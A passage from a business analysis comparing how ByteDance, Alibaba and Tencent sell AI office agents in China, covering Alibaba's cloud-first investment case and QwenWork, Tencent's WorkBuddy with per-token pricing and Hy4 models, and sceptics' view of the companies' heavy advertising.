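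Liang's answer showed that Feishu still mattered to ByteDance, but Xie continued to report to Zhao, and the new agents carried Doubao's name. Those agents may make ByteDance need Feishu more than before, because they need a workplace app to work in.

The change may matter more to customers who prefer another company's agent. When Feishu was a separate business, it had good reason to welcome any agent that brought in users, as it did with OpenClaw. The head of Doubao now runs Feishu and has his own agent to sell. As of September, ByteDance was still promoting Feishu as open to both.

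## Alibaba's case: sell computing power first and office software on top of it

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, thinks businesses want more AI computing power than the industry can supply, so a cloud company that builds data centres early will win customers. He expects good models and office agents to then give those customers reasons to buy more. Liang Rubo's argument for owning the workplace app is based instead on how employees work.

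### Why Eddie Wu wants to spend first

Wu describes AI computing as an asset-heavy business in which capital expenditure has to come before growth (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Customers who need servers now may not wait for a cloud company to build a data centre. In August 2026, Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares to fund AI, mainly infrastructure. Wu regards the return as fairly certain and expects the investment to pay for itself within three years.

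Wu has become more confident about AI over the year. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Alibaba (2026) called AI "one of our primary growth engines". On the results call of 20 August 2026, he called it the company's "most certain growth engine", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. He told analysts that demand for computing would continue to exceed supply, citing what customers were saying and contracts in preparation.

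Some customers have also paid in advance, which is better evidence of demand than Alibaba's own account of its orders. In its September-quarter results, Alibaba reported a rise in prepayments for cloud services, which offset part of the cash it spent on infrastructure. Customers who pay before using a service must be fairly sure they will need it, or worried that they won't be able to get it later.

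Wu expects agents to keep demand growing. An agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one job, and between calls it opens files, searches databases and runs other programs. So it needs ordinary processors, storage and networking as well as AI chips, and Alibaba sells all of these. In March, Wu said agents would make the market for companies like Alibaba "grow exponentially", according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*. Companies have traditionally spent only about 5% of their revenue on cloud services and software, according to VectorShift's summary of the same call. If agents do work that companies now pay people to do, the money for them could come from the much larger budget for staff.

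Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, said in August that servers with AI chips typically break even within three years and last five, so they should bring in cash for at least two more years after that. For example, a server that cost three million yuan and earned one million a year after running costs would earn two million more than it cost by the end of its fifth year, a return of about 20% a year. If it earned only 750,000 yuan a year, it would take four years to break even, and the return would fall by more than half, to about 8%.

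Alibaba hopes to shorten the payback period to between two and two and a half years. To do this, it plans to use more of its own chips, build data centres with partners and collect more money in advance. But that payback period applies only to servers that paying customers use. Servers that answer free questions in the Qwen app or train the next Qwen model earn little or nothing directly.

The demand Wu describes also comes from varied customers. 饶 lists AI laboratories that train and run models, followed by internet companies, carmakers, robot makers, banks and biotechnology firms. A bank that uses AI to process loans can pay for computing power from its income, but many AI laboratories still depend on investors, so their demand could fall quickly if funding became scarce.

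The first serious setback was in the supply of chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that data centres anywhere in the world would need a licence for advanced AI chips if they might provide computing power to companies in China. Three days later, Wu told analysts that Alibaba's target for cloud growth next year would probably be 30% to 45%, compared with 53% in the quarter just ended. He expected growth to return to more than 50% in 2028, but warned that Alibaba might cut its long-term plan for 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

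Wu still said customers wanted more computing power than Alibaba could sell. But Alibaba can't invest in more capacity without chips, and it will have to make more of them itself.

### How the layers sell one another

Alibaba's name for its approach is "full-stack AI", meaning that it owns every layer from the chip to the office agent.

| Layer | What Alibaba offers | How it can lead to other sales |
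|---|---|---|
| Chips | Zhenwu processors from its chip company, T-Head | They give the cloud more computing power to rent out |
| Cloud | Computing, storage, databases and networking | Customers who keep their data there can easily add AI |
| Models | Qwen and models from other companies | Every request uses the cloud's computing power |
| Applications | QwenWork and tools for merchants and exporters | Every job uses models, and often storage and databases |

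T-Head makes the first layer less dependent on foreign suppliers. It had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60% served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. In August, Alibaba began renting out "supernodes", which link many of its Zhenwu M890 chips so closely that they can work together on one very large model. The next chip, the V900, is due in the first quarter of 2027, but Wu expects T-Head's new generation to reach large-scale production only gradually, over 2027 and 2028.

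Selling office software can also increase demand for the computing power it runs on. Suppose a furniture maker asks QwenWork to compare this month's orders with its stock and draft a list of what to buy. The agent fetches the figures from a database, sends them to a Qwen model, runs a small program to check the sums and saves a spreadsheet. The furniture maker has bought one office product, but the job has used a model, ordinary processors, AI chips and storage.

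Whether this counts as four sales or one sale with three costs depends on how Alibaba charges the customer. If the furniture maker pays by use, a bigger job brings in more money. If it pays a fixed fee or nothing, Alibaba bears the cost of the extra computing. An application helps the cloud business only when someone outside Alibaba pays for the computing it uses.

Customers who rent computing power can also go on to buy the models and software that run on it. A carmaker that rents chips from Alibaba to train its driving software already has its data in Alibaba's cloud, a contract and engineers who know the system, so it can add a Qwen model for customer service without looking for another supplier. In November 2025, Wu said that more customers were choosing suppliers that offered every layer of the technology, and that customers who used more AI also bought more computing and storage, according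 to MarketBeat (2025).

Cloud revenue from outside customers has grown faster since then. Year-on-year growth was 29% in the September quarter of 2025, 45% in the June quarter of 2026 and, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*, 64% in the September quarter of 2026. Recurring revenue, which excludes sales of computing equipment, grew 67% in that last quarter, so large one-off hardware deals do not explain the rise.

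These figures fit Wu's account, but they would look much the same if customers were short of computing power and bought it wherever they could. A better test would be the share of customers who buy at one layer and later add another.

Alibaba also gives models away to sell computing power. Many Qwen models are open-weight, including Qwen3.8-Max, the company's flagship in August. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reported that Wu wanted Qwen to have the same role in AI that Android, Google's free operating system, has in phones. People have downloaded Qwen models more than three billion times and made over 300,000 variants. Alibaba (2026) says this popularity leads to cloud sales.

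The size of the best models helps Alibaba sell computing power. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even at one byte each, they take up 2.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an office computer has. A company that wants to use the free model will probably have to rent machines to run it, and Alibaba has prepared its supernodes for models of this size.

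Customers can run Qwen's open-weight models on a competitor's servers or their own, so they don't have to rent computing power from Alibaba. Google earns money from Android partly because most Android phones outside China come with its search engine and app shop, but Qwen's open-weight models aren't tied to Alibaba's cloud in that way. Downloads are also a poor guide to sales, since one programmer may download the same model many times.

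Alibaba's cloud business also gains from hosting other companies' models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 runs on Alibaba's M890 supernodes and serves outside customers there. In August, Alibaba's management said that the company's own models still brought in most of its model revenue, but that other companies' models contributed a good deal and had similar gross margins. Alibaba can therefore earn money from customers who prefer Kimi to Qwen, which gives it an advantage over a business that depends on its own model being the best.

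An analyst on the same call asked which layer would end up with most of the profit. Management said chips and cloud infrastructure for now, but added that this could change as the technology develops and that Alibaba would benefit either way because it has all the layers. Having every layer is a sensible hedge if nobody knows which will profit most, but it is expensive because Alibaba has to keep up with specialists in each one, including those that may never be profitable.

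### Three agents become QwenWork

At the top layer, Alibaba had several products for similar work. In August 2026 it merged QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong into QwenWork. QoderWork grew out of Qoder, Alibaba's tool for programmers, and MuleRun began as a marketplace for agents. Wukong, an agent platform for companies, was closely linked to DingTalk.

The merger gave Alibaba a single office agent to develop and sell. Customers no longer had to guess which of the three Alibaba would still support in a few years. The new name connects the agent to Qwen, the brand Alibaba had spent billions of yuan promoting to consumers during the Lunar New Year.

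Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) presents QwenWork as a product for raising the productivity of whole organisations that also helps individuals with everyday tasks. Wu told analysts he expected such agents to become another source of growth in annualised revenue.

Version 2.0 followed within months and moved the product further towards organisations. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) describes it as a step from agents that serve one person to agents that serve teams. ByteDance made the same move with its AI coworkers. Team products benefit the seller because they become harder to replace as more colleagues rely on them.

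QwenWork has also added Enterprise Context, a function that helps a company bring together its internal documents, meeting records and similar material. This gives QwenWork the kind of company information that Doubao Work gets from Feishu's records. When a sales assistant asks for a new quote, for example, the agent needs to find the price the customer accepted last time and the discount a manager promised in a meeting.

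According to 程, Alibaba reported wide adoption of QwenWork across industries in its November results. This claim is vaguer than the figures for ByteDance's Doubao Work (eight million daily users) and Tencent's WorkBuddy ($500 million of annualised revenue), so it is hard to tell how QwenWork compares with them.

### DingTalk's part, and where each product appears in the accounts

DingTalk gives QwenWork a way to reach companies. Alibaba calls DingTalk and its cloud business a "natural gateway" to its existing business customers and working routines. Approvals in DingTalk already follow fixed steps, so an agent can start with those. For instance, it could check that an expense claim has a receipt and stays within the limit before a manager approves it.

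Alibaba also connects QwenWork to other companies' workplace software. It has a reason to sell the agent even to a company that will never use DingTalk, because the agent's jobs still use Qwen models and Alibaba's computing power. ByteDance, by contrast, wants its own agent and Feishu to make each other more useful.

The company changed its accounts in the June quarter to match this strategy. It now reports four segments:

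| Segment | Main contents | Revenue, June quarter 2026 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba E-commerce Group | Taobao, Tmall, fast delivery, international shopping and wholesale | 205.9 |
| AI Cloud and Compute Services | Alibaba Cloud and T-Head | 48.4 |
| AI Labs and Applications | Model laboratories, the Qwen app and QwenWork | 3.3 |
| All others | Maps, health, media, games and "other technology businesses" | 28.8 |

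QwenWork belongs to AI Labs and Applications. Alibaba previously counted it, the Qwen app and the model laboratories under "All others", along with DingTalk. Alibaba does not name DingTalk in the new list, but it probably remains in "All others" as one of the "other technology businesses" at the end of that segment's description.

If so, when a company buys a DingTalk plan and QwenWork together, the revenue is split between two segments, and neither shows the combined amount. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether DingTalk helps sell QwenWork.

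The same difficulty affects Wu's wider argument. Alibaba reports a profit for its cloud segment and a loss for AI Labs and Applications. The cloud segment's AI product revenue includes access to models, but the laboratories bear the cost of developing Qwen. Unless the cloud business pays the laboratories full price for the models, its profit leaves out part of the cost of attracting customers. Anyone who accepts Wu's claim that models help sell computing power should therefore look at the two segments together.

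### Selling to cloud customers, merchants and exporters

Alibaba has told its cloud sales staff to also sell QwenWork. They already deal with the people who buy technology for large companies, and can add the agent to a contract for computing power. DingTalk is better placed to reach small firms that have never rented a server. The cloud staff's success will partly depend on how well they understand office work, because the manager who would use the agent may care little about the processors it runs on.

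Shopkeepers on Taobao and Tmall are a third group. They already pay Alibaba advertising fees and commissions, which came to 75 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026. In October, Alibaba launched an edition of QwenWork for them that connects to their shop data and does some of the work of running the shop. Alibaba has an advantage here because it holds each shop's sales records, which a rival's agent would need permission to use.

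Merchants have reasons to be cautious. Several told 饶's publication that Alibaba's earlier AI tools worked less well than they had hoped. Product pictures could come out distorted, which is a problem for clothes shops because customers return what doesn't look like the photograph. The text often needed editing, and some functions cost extra, which gave merchants little reason to continue. The new edition does different work and may do it better, but Alibaba will need to show that it saves merchants money or raises their sales.

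Merchants may also have less to spend. Alibaba's income from their advertising and commissions fell by 5% in the September quarter because the company changed how it records subsidies. Without that change, the income would have grown by only 1%. A merchant whose sales are flat will probably compare the price of an agent with that of another advertisement.

Exporters have adopted AI faster. Accio, Alibaba's AI workbench for companies that trade across borders, had 100,000 paying customers in the September quarter, twice as many as in the previous quarter. Small exporters have a clear use for it because they have to answer foreign buyers in the buyers' languages, often at night.

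Accio's revenue is probably still small. Alibaba's global wholesale business, which most likely includes Accio, took in 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter and 14.3 billion in the September quarter. If the 50,000 new paying companies had accounted for the whole increase, each would have paid about 7,000 yuan for the quarter. Some of the increase surely came from elsewhere, so the typical customer probably pays much less. Still, Accio is the clearest case so far of Alibaba persuading many small companies to pay for an AI application.

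### The targets and the progress towards them

Alibaba has three targets, two for the whole cloud business and one for models and applications:

| Target | Latest position | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 billion of cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030 | About $28 billion a year, by a rough estimate | Growth of just under 40% a year |
| A 20% profit margin on the cloud business by 2030 | 14.5% in the September quarter | 5.5 percentage points |
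| 30 billion yuan of annualised model and application revenue by the end of 2026 | More than 16 billion yuan in August | Almost a doubling in under five months |

The first target is in dollars. StatementDog's summary of the August call gives it as 100 billion yuan, but outside customers already spend more than that.

Outside customers' current cloud spending can be estimated from the June quarter, when AI products brought in 12.4 billion yuan, or 35% of cloud revenue from those customers. That puts their total spending for the quarter at about 35 billion yuan, or 73% of the segment's revenue. If they also accounted for 73% in the September quarter of 2025, 64% growth since then brings the latest quarter to about 48 billion yuan, an annual rate of a little over $28 billion.

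Growth of just under 40% a year until 2030 is slower than Alibaba's current pace and in the middle of the range Wu gave for next year. If the business grew by 30% next year, the bottom of that range, it would then have to grow by about 41% a year to reach the target. Wu kept the target in November despite the American rule. The bank Mizuho expects the rule to delay Alibaba's growth without changing the case for investing in it. Both views depend on T-Head delivering large numbers of competitive chips in 2027 and 2028, when the whole business will be far larger than it is now.

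The margin has risen from 7% in the June quarter of 2025 to 12% a year later and 14.5% in September. Wu said in August that AI products earn much higher gross margins than the average cloud service, so their growing share of sales should lift the margin further. Xu gave another reason, which is that Alibaba can charge more because computing power is scarce. That may not last, because customers will be able to bargain again once the industry has built enough capacity. The American rule could keep prices high for longer while leaving Alibaba with less to sell.

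The next test for Alibaba is its target for models and applications. Their annualised revenue has to grow by about 15% a month to rise from 16 billion yuan in late August to 30 billion at the end of December. Alibaba's revenue from all AI products rose by 45% between the June and September quarters, or about 13% a month. At that rate, models and applications would reach 27 or 28 billion yuan by the end of the year, just short of the target. The AI Labs and Applications segment grew by only 33% between the two quarters, and at that rate models and applications would reach about 24 billion.

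## Tencent's case: give the office assistant away and charge heavy users by the token

For years, Tencent was wary of selling software to Chinese companies. On an earnings call on 18 November 2026, Martin Lau explained why the office agent WorkBuddy had changed the company's view. His plan starts with individual users, who pay only if they need more than the free allowance, whereas Alibaba's starts with data centres and ByteDance's with a workplace app.

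### Martin Lau's argument

The commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) quotes two reasons from the call in *小微日活3000万*. First, AI services avoid piracy. People can copy a program that runs on their own computers, but an AI model runs on its supplier's servers, so the supplier can charge anyone who logs in. Second, WorkBuddy does so many valuable jobs inside a company that the whole package is worth paying for.

Lau compared this with online games. Pirates could easily copy a game on a disc. Connecting games to servers curbed piracy, and selling items inside the game then let keen players spend far more than the price of a disc. In Lau's words, spending could move up the demand curve, meaning each customer could pay closer to what the product was worth to them.

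Suppose 100 people find an agent useful. Ninety would pay up to 50 yuan a month, nine would pay up to 500 and one would pay up to 5,000.

| Price | People who pay | Monthly revenue (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 yuan for everyone | 100 | 5,000 |
| 500 yuan for everyone | 10 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 yuan for everyone | 1 | 5,000 |
| Each pays by use, up to their limit | 100 | 14,000 |

A single subscription price either undercharges heavy users or drives away everyone else. Charging by use brings in almost three times as much, provided the people who use the agent most also value it most. Lau said some WorkBuddy users already spend as much as 40,000 yuan a month on tokens, more than any ordinary office subscription would cost one person.

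He also expects WorkBuddy to grow faster than Tencent is used to. Internet businesses rarely doubled, but successful AI products often grow tenfold, and he thinks WorkBuddy is on that path, according to 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026). Charging by use makes this more plausible, because revenue can grow with both the number of users and how much each one uses. If the number of users triples and each spends a little over three times as much, revenue grows tenfold. WorkBuddy's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than five times its second-quarter revenue, which was probably small because Tencent only launched the business edition in June.

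Piracy explains less than Lau suggests. DingTalk, Feishu and Tencent Meeting also run on their owners' servers, but competition kept them largely free for years, and the same could happen to agents. The comparison with games also leaves out computing costs. Giving a magic sword to one more player costs a games company almost nothing, but selling a customer 40,000 yuan of tokens is profitable only if Tencent can supply them for less than that. These costs also support Lau's case, though, because companies can't afford to give away unlimited tokens for as long as they gave away chat and video calls.

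### From a desktop program to ten million daily users

The WorkBuddy team had been building agents since 2024, according to 数智前线's *从办公Agent到开放平台，WorkBuddy在赌什么？* (2026). In early 2026, the team judged that better models had made agents capable of some real work. Tencent launched WorkBuddy in March.

WorkBuddy began as a desktop program rather than a feature of WeCom, probably because office staff keep many of their files on their computers. A desktop agent can open those files and save the results whichever chat app the company uses. Employees can also try a desktop program before their employer has decided to buy anything. The research firm iiMedia, cited by Yicai Global, notes that AI office assistants mainly attract individuals, unlike traditional office software.

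Tencent's structure may also have mattered. WeCom belongs to the division that runs WeChat, while WorkBuddy comes from the cloud division under Dowson Tong. Tong's division could release a desktop program without first agreeing with the WeChat division on how an agent should handle WeCom's chats.

The business edition followed in June. That month, an article by someone who had used WorkBuddy for three months shook the team, one of WorkBuddy's partners told 数智前线. The writer complained that WorkBuddy could answer all sorts of questions once connected to a company's management software, but couldn't get far into the work itself.

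Tencent's AI products were also competing with each other. 钛媒体's *Hy3发布后，腾讯的生产力AI走向收敛* counts eight, often from different teams and sometimes running on different models, and likens them to princes fighting over a throne. In July, the WorkBuddy team absorbed the team behind one of them, an agent called QClaw. In the emerging division of labour the article describes, Tencent's own Hunyuan (or "Hy") models plan a task, WorkBuddy carries it out, and Tencent's older office products supply functions for WorkBuddy to use.

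On 2 September, Tencent opened WorkBuddy to outside software makers, partly in answer to the complaint about depth. Yu Hongxiao, who runs the open platform, uses month-end accounts to explain why Tencent needs these companies. A model can read a receipt and add up figures, but the bank statements are in the online bank, the invoices in the tax system and the vouchers in the company's accounting software. Even with all three, it may be unable to determine whether a mismatch is a missing entry, a duplicate or a payment still on its way. An accounting software firm can write down how accountants tell these apart, as instructions for the agent.

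Lin Zuolu, who manages WorkBuddy's partnerships, says the quality of a result is the product of every part of the system: the model, the software around it, the company's information, the tools and the connections to other systems. If each of those five parts worked nine times out of ten, the whole job would succeed only about 59% of the time. A better model improves only one of them, which is a good reason to bring in specialists.

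*腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (降噪NoNoise, 2026) reports that WorkBuddy had handled nine billion requests and its team had released 100 major versions by the end of October. It had more than 10 million daily users in early November. Lau said 60% of China's 100 largest companies were customers, and *腾讯 WorkBuddy 日活跃用户数超 1000 万* (杨, 2026) reports that half of the largest 500 were. A company can count as a customer even if most of its staff don't use WorkBuddy, so these shares don't show how widely it is used within each company.

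Tencent reported in its third-quarter results that WorkBuddy's users consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, which it believes is the most of any AI application in China. That is about 10 million tokens per user, or the length of dozens of long novels. Usage can be this high because an agent resends the instructions, the files and the results so far to the model at each step. A job that takes 50 steps and sends 40,000 tokens at each one uses two million tokens.

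DoNews' *WorkBuddy、豆包、千问、Kimi横评* tested WorkBuddy and three other office agents by giving each the same 4,510 monthly records of drinks shops and asking for a report. The September data had 942 records but only 940 shops, because two appeared twice, and only WorkBuddy removed the duplicates. QwenWork added the months together and reported one brand's three airport shops as 27. One test on one set of data can't settle which agent is best, but a manager who reads only the finished report could easily miss mistakes like these.

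### How WorkBuddy connects to Tencent's office apps

Tencent connected WorkBuddy to its other office products in stages. On 23 September, it added five of them to WorkBuddy's business edition, including Tencent Docs, a cloud drive and a company knowledge base called Lexiang. On 29 October, it released BuddyOne, a wider suite in which WorkBuddy also connects to Tencent Meeting and the note-taking tool ima. With one account, an employee can get answers based on any documents, meeting records and knowledge bases they have authorised WorkBuddy to use, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026).

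In Tencent Docs, people and the agent work on the same file. An employee can write an instruction into the text, and the software merges the agent's changes and records who altered which passage. Meeting notes and plans stored there also become background material for later jobs, as IT168's *腾讯WorkBuddy企业版办公套件化升级* (2026) explains. Someone starting a new project can pass a document to WorkBuddy with one click instead of gathering the material again.

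WeCom is harder to connect. Feishu and DingTalk put their AI assistants directly into the chat window, and WeCom has its own assistant, Dayuan. WorkBuddy and WeCom connected in both directions in October, according to 钛媒体's *当企业微信遇上WorkBuddy，AI 办公真正的王炸组合出现了*, but a Tencent employee told 降噪NoNoise that WorkBuddy runs alongside Dayuan. Dayuan controls access to sensitive material such as chat records and exchanges information with WorkBuddy only after authorisation.

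A sales manager might ask WorkBuddy to write a new offer for a customer. WorkBuddy can look up their past discussions in Tencent Meeting records and the current prices in Tencent Docs. If the customer asked for a discount in a WeCom chat, WorkBuddy has to get that message through Dayuan. This extra step may slow the work and create more chances for error, but it gives some protection to customers who never agreed to let an agent read their messages.

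Tencent's rivals still can't easily copy WeCom's link to customers on WeChat. The dairy company Yili plans and runs its marketing with WorkBuddy, WeCom and a Tencent tool for building agents. IT168 reports that Yili's online sales team became more than 50% more efficient, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

Tencent's experience casts some doubt on Liang Rubo's argument that the agent, the model and the workplace app belong in one business. Tencent owned all three, but its agent attracted millions of users while the connection to WeCom was still unfinished. An agent that mainly works with files can evidently gain users without a workplace app. A closer link may matter more when companies want agents to do work that involves several departments.

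### What users and companies pay

New users get a free allowance and buy extra tokens if they need more. When Tencent added Hy4, its most capable model, to WorkBuddy in early November, many users reached their limits on the first day, and Tencent increased capacity tenfold in response. A temporary free offer in WorkBuddy ended on 15 November, three days before Lau's call.

The business edition has a reported list price of 198 yuan per seat per month, twice the 99 yuan at which ByteDance began selling Doubao and Feishu together in July. Since September, Tencent's price has also included the five added products, and each employee's cloud drive space has risen from 5 to 50 gigabytes. Companies pay extra for higher versions of some of these products.

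A heavy WorkBuddy user who spends 40,000 yuan a month on tokens brings Tencent about as much revenue as 200 seats at the list price. Over the last seven days of sales before the call, WorkBuddy took in over nine million yuan a day, or nearly one yuan per daily user, compared with less than half a fen for Doubao before it had subscriptions.

Business customers want to control such bills. Staff share a pool of credits across the products, and an administrator can see on one page how many each product uses. 游 (2026), in *WorkBuddy又有大动作*, reports that careless token use had left companies with bigger bills and little benefit. Someone at a state-owned company told the same outlet that one of the company's two goals for AI this year was to get back more than it spent.

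Tong also promises customers that he will reduce what they spend on data centres, cloud services and tokens, and increase what they get in return by connecting the agent to more of their information, according to 时代财经's *如何保持在AI生产力赛道的领先身位？* (2026). Lau, however, wants heavy users to keep buying tokens, and the controls that make WorkBuddy acceptable to a finance director also make it easy to stop those users from buying more. Tencent will earn more from these companies only if they can see that the extra tokens pay for themselves.

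### Hy4 flash to win customers, Hy4 to earn money

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November and a much cheaper model, Hy4 flash, on 16 November. Hy4 can understand images, which earlier versions could not. At release, it ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a public ranking of how well models carry out tasks. Its rate of invented answers fell to 7.2%, from 12.95% in the August preview. EconoTimes' *Tencent Sets Separate Goals for Hy4 and Hy4 Flash Models* (2026) reports that Tencent designed Hy4 for longer tasks and flash for low cost.

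Hy4 flash is cheap mainly because it does less computing for each token, using only 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters (about 5%). In Tencent's own tests, a task costs a twentieth as much as with Hy4, and Tencent charges a twentieth of Hy4's price. 极客公园's *腾讯 Hy4 flash 实测* (2026) found the model fast and good enough for everyday jobs such as fixing code and helping with office decisions.

Low prices matter more for agents than for chatbots because agents use so many tokens. 极客公园 notes that on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, agents used about seven times as many tokens in late September as people calling models directly. Users of Hy4 flash used more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day, and the model topped OpenRouter's daily ranking.

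On the November call, JPMorgan analyst Alex Yao asked whether so much cheap use in WorkBuddy would lower the average price of a token. Lau replied that Tencent uses flash to win customers and the stronger models to earn money. People can try an agent cheaply on flash and move to Hy4 when they need something better.

Only a few users have to move from flash to Hy4 for this to work. If 100 users each spend one yuan a day on flash, Tencent takes in 100 yuan. If five of them switch to Hy4 and use the same number of tokens, they pay 20 yuan each, and the total rises to 195. But Tencent loses the same 95 yuan if five Hy4 users decide that flash is good enough and switch to it.

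Which model people move to depends on how far ahead the stronger one stays. IT168 reports that flash performs slightly better overall than the Hy4 preview, released on 28 August. Tencent's cheapest model could therefore do work that had needed its best model less than three months earlier. Tencent has to keep producing better models to give people a reason to pay twenty times as much.

Tencent had been releasing a major version of its model about every two months, but Lau told analysts that the new American rule on computing power would affect training and that the next version might take longer. Tencent can still run its existing models on Chinese chips. For a while, it may find it easier to win customers with cheap models than to earn money from new ones.

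### Why Tencent buys other companies' models

WorkBuddy's users can also choose models from other companies, including Kimi and DeepSeek. Lau said WorkBuddy had become the largest customer of almost all of China's open-weight models. Tencent can run these models on its own servers or pay their makers for access, but it hasn't disclosed the split.

Tencent had little choice at first but to let WorkBuddy use other companies' models. It rebuilt the systems behind its own models in February and had only a preview of Hy3 ready by late April, more than a month after WorkBuddy's launch. An agent limited to Tencent's models would have started at a disadvantage. Tencent had also seen how many users a good model from another company could attract when it added DeepSeek to Yuanbao a year earlier.

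Offering a choice of models still makes sense now that Hy4 is competitive. Customers who prefer Kimi for a job can switch to it without leaving WorkBuddy, so Tencent keeps the account, the stored documents and the token sales. Tencent's cloud service TokenHub gives programmers a similar choice, selling access to models from several makers on one bill. If the American rule delays Tencent's next model, Tencent could rely partly on other companies' models, although the rule affects Chinese laboratories in general.

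Under this arrangement, Tencent has to share the revenue with any model maker it pays for access, and some of those makers are also competitors. Moonshot AI sells Kimi as an office agent, so every improvement that makes Kimi more useful inside WorkBuddy also makes it a stronger rival outside. Tencent is betting that customers will care more about the product they work in than about the model behind it.

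### Yuanbao and Tencent's reasons for the change

Yuanbao, Tencent's other large AI product for the public, did much worse. Lau told investors that it had fallen short, that Tencent had cut its spending, and that gaining users was no longer the company's main goal. Tencent now wants to improve what Yuanbao can do, particularly in search. It already uses Yuanbao's search in its business products and sells it to other internet companies.

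The cut shows in Tencent's marketing costs, which grew by 44% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, when the Lunar New Year giveaway took place, then by 26% in the second quarter and 6% in the third. Tencent is still paying to attract AI users, though. In its results, it attributed the third-quarter increase mainly to promoting its AI products, and WorkBuddy was the only one it named.

WorkBuddy came from a team that had already been working on agents for two years, but Yuanbao's failure gave Tencent a strong reason to put WorkBuddy first. The holiday giveaway had brought Yuanbao few lasting users, while office workers were adopting a new product that some of them would pay for. On the day ByteDance launched Doubao Work, Tong wrote a long internal letter about the contest between Yuanbao and Doubao. 钛媒体's *腾讯 WorkBuddy，学不会豆包工作？* remarks that the battle of the chatbots was already over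 by then.

Lau's account of the business model leaves out this defeat and Tencent's fear of what AI could do to its business. On 11 November, Tencent's founder, Ma Huateng, told staff that AI could overturn even core businesses that looked secure, and called this a matter of life and death. Half the company was to defend existing businesses, and the other half was to look for new ones. Management named WorkBuddy as the first success among the new businesses.

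Tencent hasn't given up on consumers either. It is testing an assistant called Xiaowei inside WeChat, where 30 million people a day already use it. Lau expects opening Xiaowei to all 1.4 billion WeChat users would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did earlier in the year, because Xiaowei runs on a small model and is deliberately less powerful than the best assistants. Tencent also doesn't have to pay people to try Xiaowei, since they already use WeChat every day.

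## The sceptics' case: the race for users has moved to the office

Tencent cut its spending on Yuanbao in 2026 but ran a large advertising campaign for WorkBuddy. Sceptics think ByteDance and Alibaba have made much the same switch. In their view, all three companies are still paying to attract users in the hope of earning money from them later, but are now seeking those users in the office.

The best evidence for this is 晚点LatePost's *字节阿里腾讯要为AI办公打10亿元广告，一线销售还在等订单* (2026), published on 2 December. Alibaba plans to spend about 400 million yuan on advertising QwenWork in the first half of 2027, and ByteDance has a similar budget for Doubao Work. Tencent's budget for WorkBuddy brings the total to more than one billion yuan in six months, which is more than either of the model makers Zhipu and MiniMax took in during the first half of 2026. LatePost also reports that the three companies care most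 about revenue and about daily users, the main measure of the chatbot race.

### Billboards, livestreams and free months

WorkBuddy's advertising campaign began in May 2026, two months after the launch. Its advertisements ran from Zhichun Road in Beijing to the high-tech park in Shenzhen, and filled the feeds of the leading phone apps. 界面新闻 described this as saturation advertising, which Tencent had rarely used in recent years. People in Tencent's cloud division said the company quickly approved most of the team's requests for computing power, technical help and marketing money. Some staff called WorkBuddy the third strategic product after QQ and WeChat. That comparison fits the sceptics' account, because QQ and WeChat are free messaging apps that attracted a huge audience before earning money from it.

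In September, Tencent also began advertising to corporate software buyers. It put up airport billboards with the logos of 36 WorkBuddy customers, including the broker GF Securities and the carmaker Changan, according to DoNews' *头部企业的AI底座，为何选择WorkBuddy？* (2026).

On 2 November, during the Singles' Day sales, Chen Yusen, chief executive of Alibaba's QwenWork, joined the livestream of Li Jiaqi, who is best known for selling lipstick. They offered a monthly plan for 0.01 yuan instead of the usual 28 yuan. Viewers bought 100,000 plans in half an hour, for a total of about 1,000 yuan. The plans came with about two trillion tokens in total, according to *李佳琦直播间半小时卖出2万亿Token* (陈, 2026). Chen showed viewers how to use QwenWork to write a weekly report, but also to sort the questions a child had got wrong in tests and to make a map of the world's fishing spots. LatePost reports that Eddie Wu had told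 staff to get more individuals using QwenWork.

Alibaba has since offered a free month to everyone in China who works in e-commerce, whichever shopping platform they use. It also co-hosts a competition that requires entrants to build something with QwenWork. ByteDance sells Doubao Work subscriptions in regular livestreams on Douyin.

The companies also compete over announcements. ByteDance published Doubao Work's user and revenue figures at 19:57 on 18 November, three minutes before Tencent's results call. 降噪NoNoise saw this as an attempt to upstage WorkBuddy, whose revenue Tencent had never disclosed before.

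### The first program opened at work

The campaigns make sense if a company can use the program that staff open first to sell them everything else later. According to 虎嗅网, ByteDance expects that program to be an AI assistant that calls on documents, meetings and chat as functions. *텐센트·알리바바·바이트댄스, AI 오피스 전면전* (2026), in the Korean technology daily 전자신문, also describes the contest as being over where people begin their work rather than whose model is best. The contest is largely among these three companies, whose products received about 93% of the visits to China's main desktop office agents in June 2026, according to calculations by the China consultancy Sinolytics.

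A sales manager who prepares her monthly report in a spreadsheet decides where to save it and whether to use AI. If she asks an agent for the report instead, the agent's maker can make most of those choices for her. It can use its own model, save the file in its own cloud drive and suggest its own accounting partner. It can also charge other software companies for a place among the tools its agent uses. Once her department depends on the agent, the maker can start charging for what used to be free.

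LatePost points out that Taobao, Douyin and the delivery company Meituan previously gave businesses free software for setting up shops and publishing content, brought them customers and then took a considerable part of their profits. The businesses accepted this in exchange for the customers. An agent that tidies up spreadsheets saves some time but brings in no customers, so its maker has much less to take a share of.

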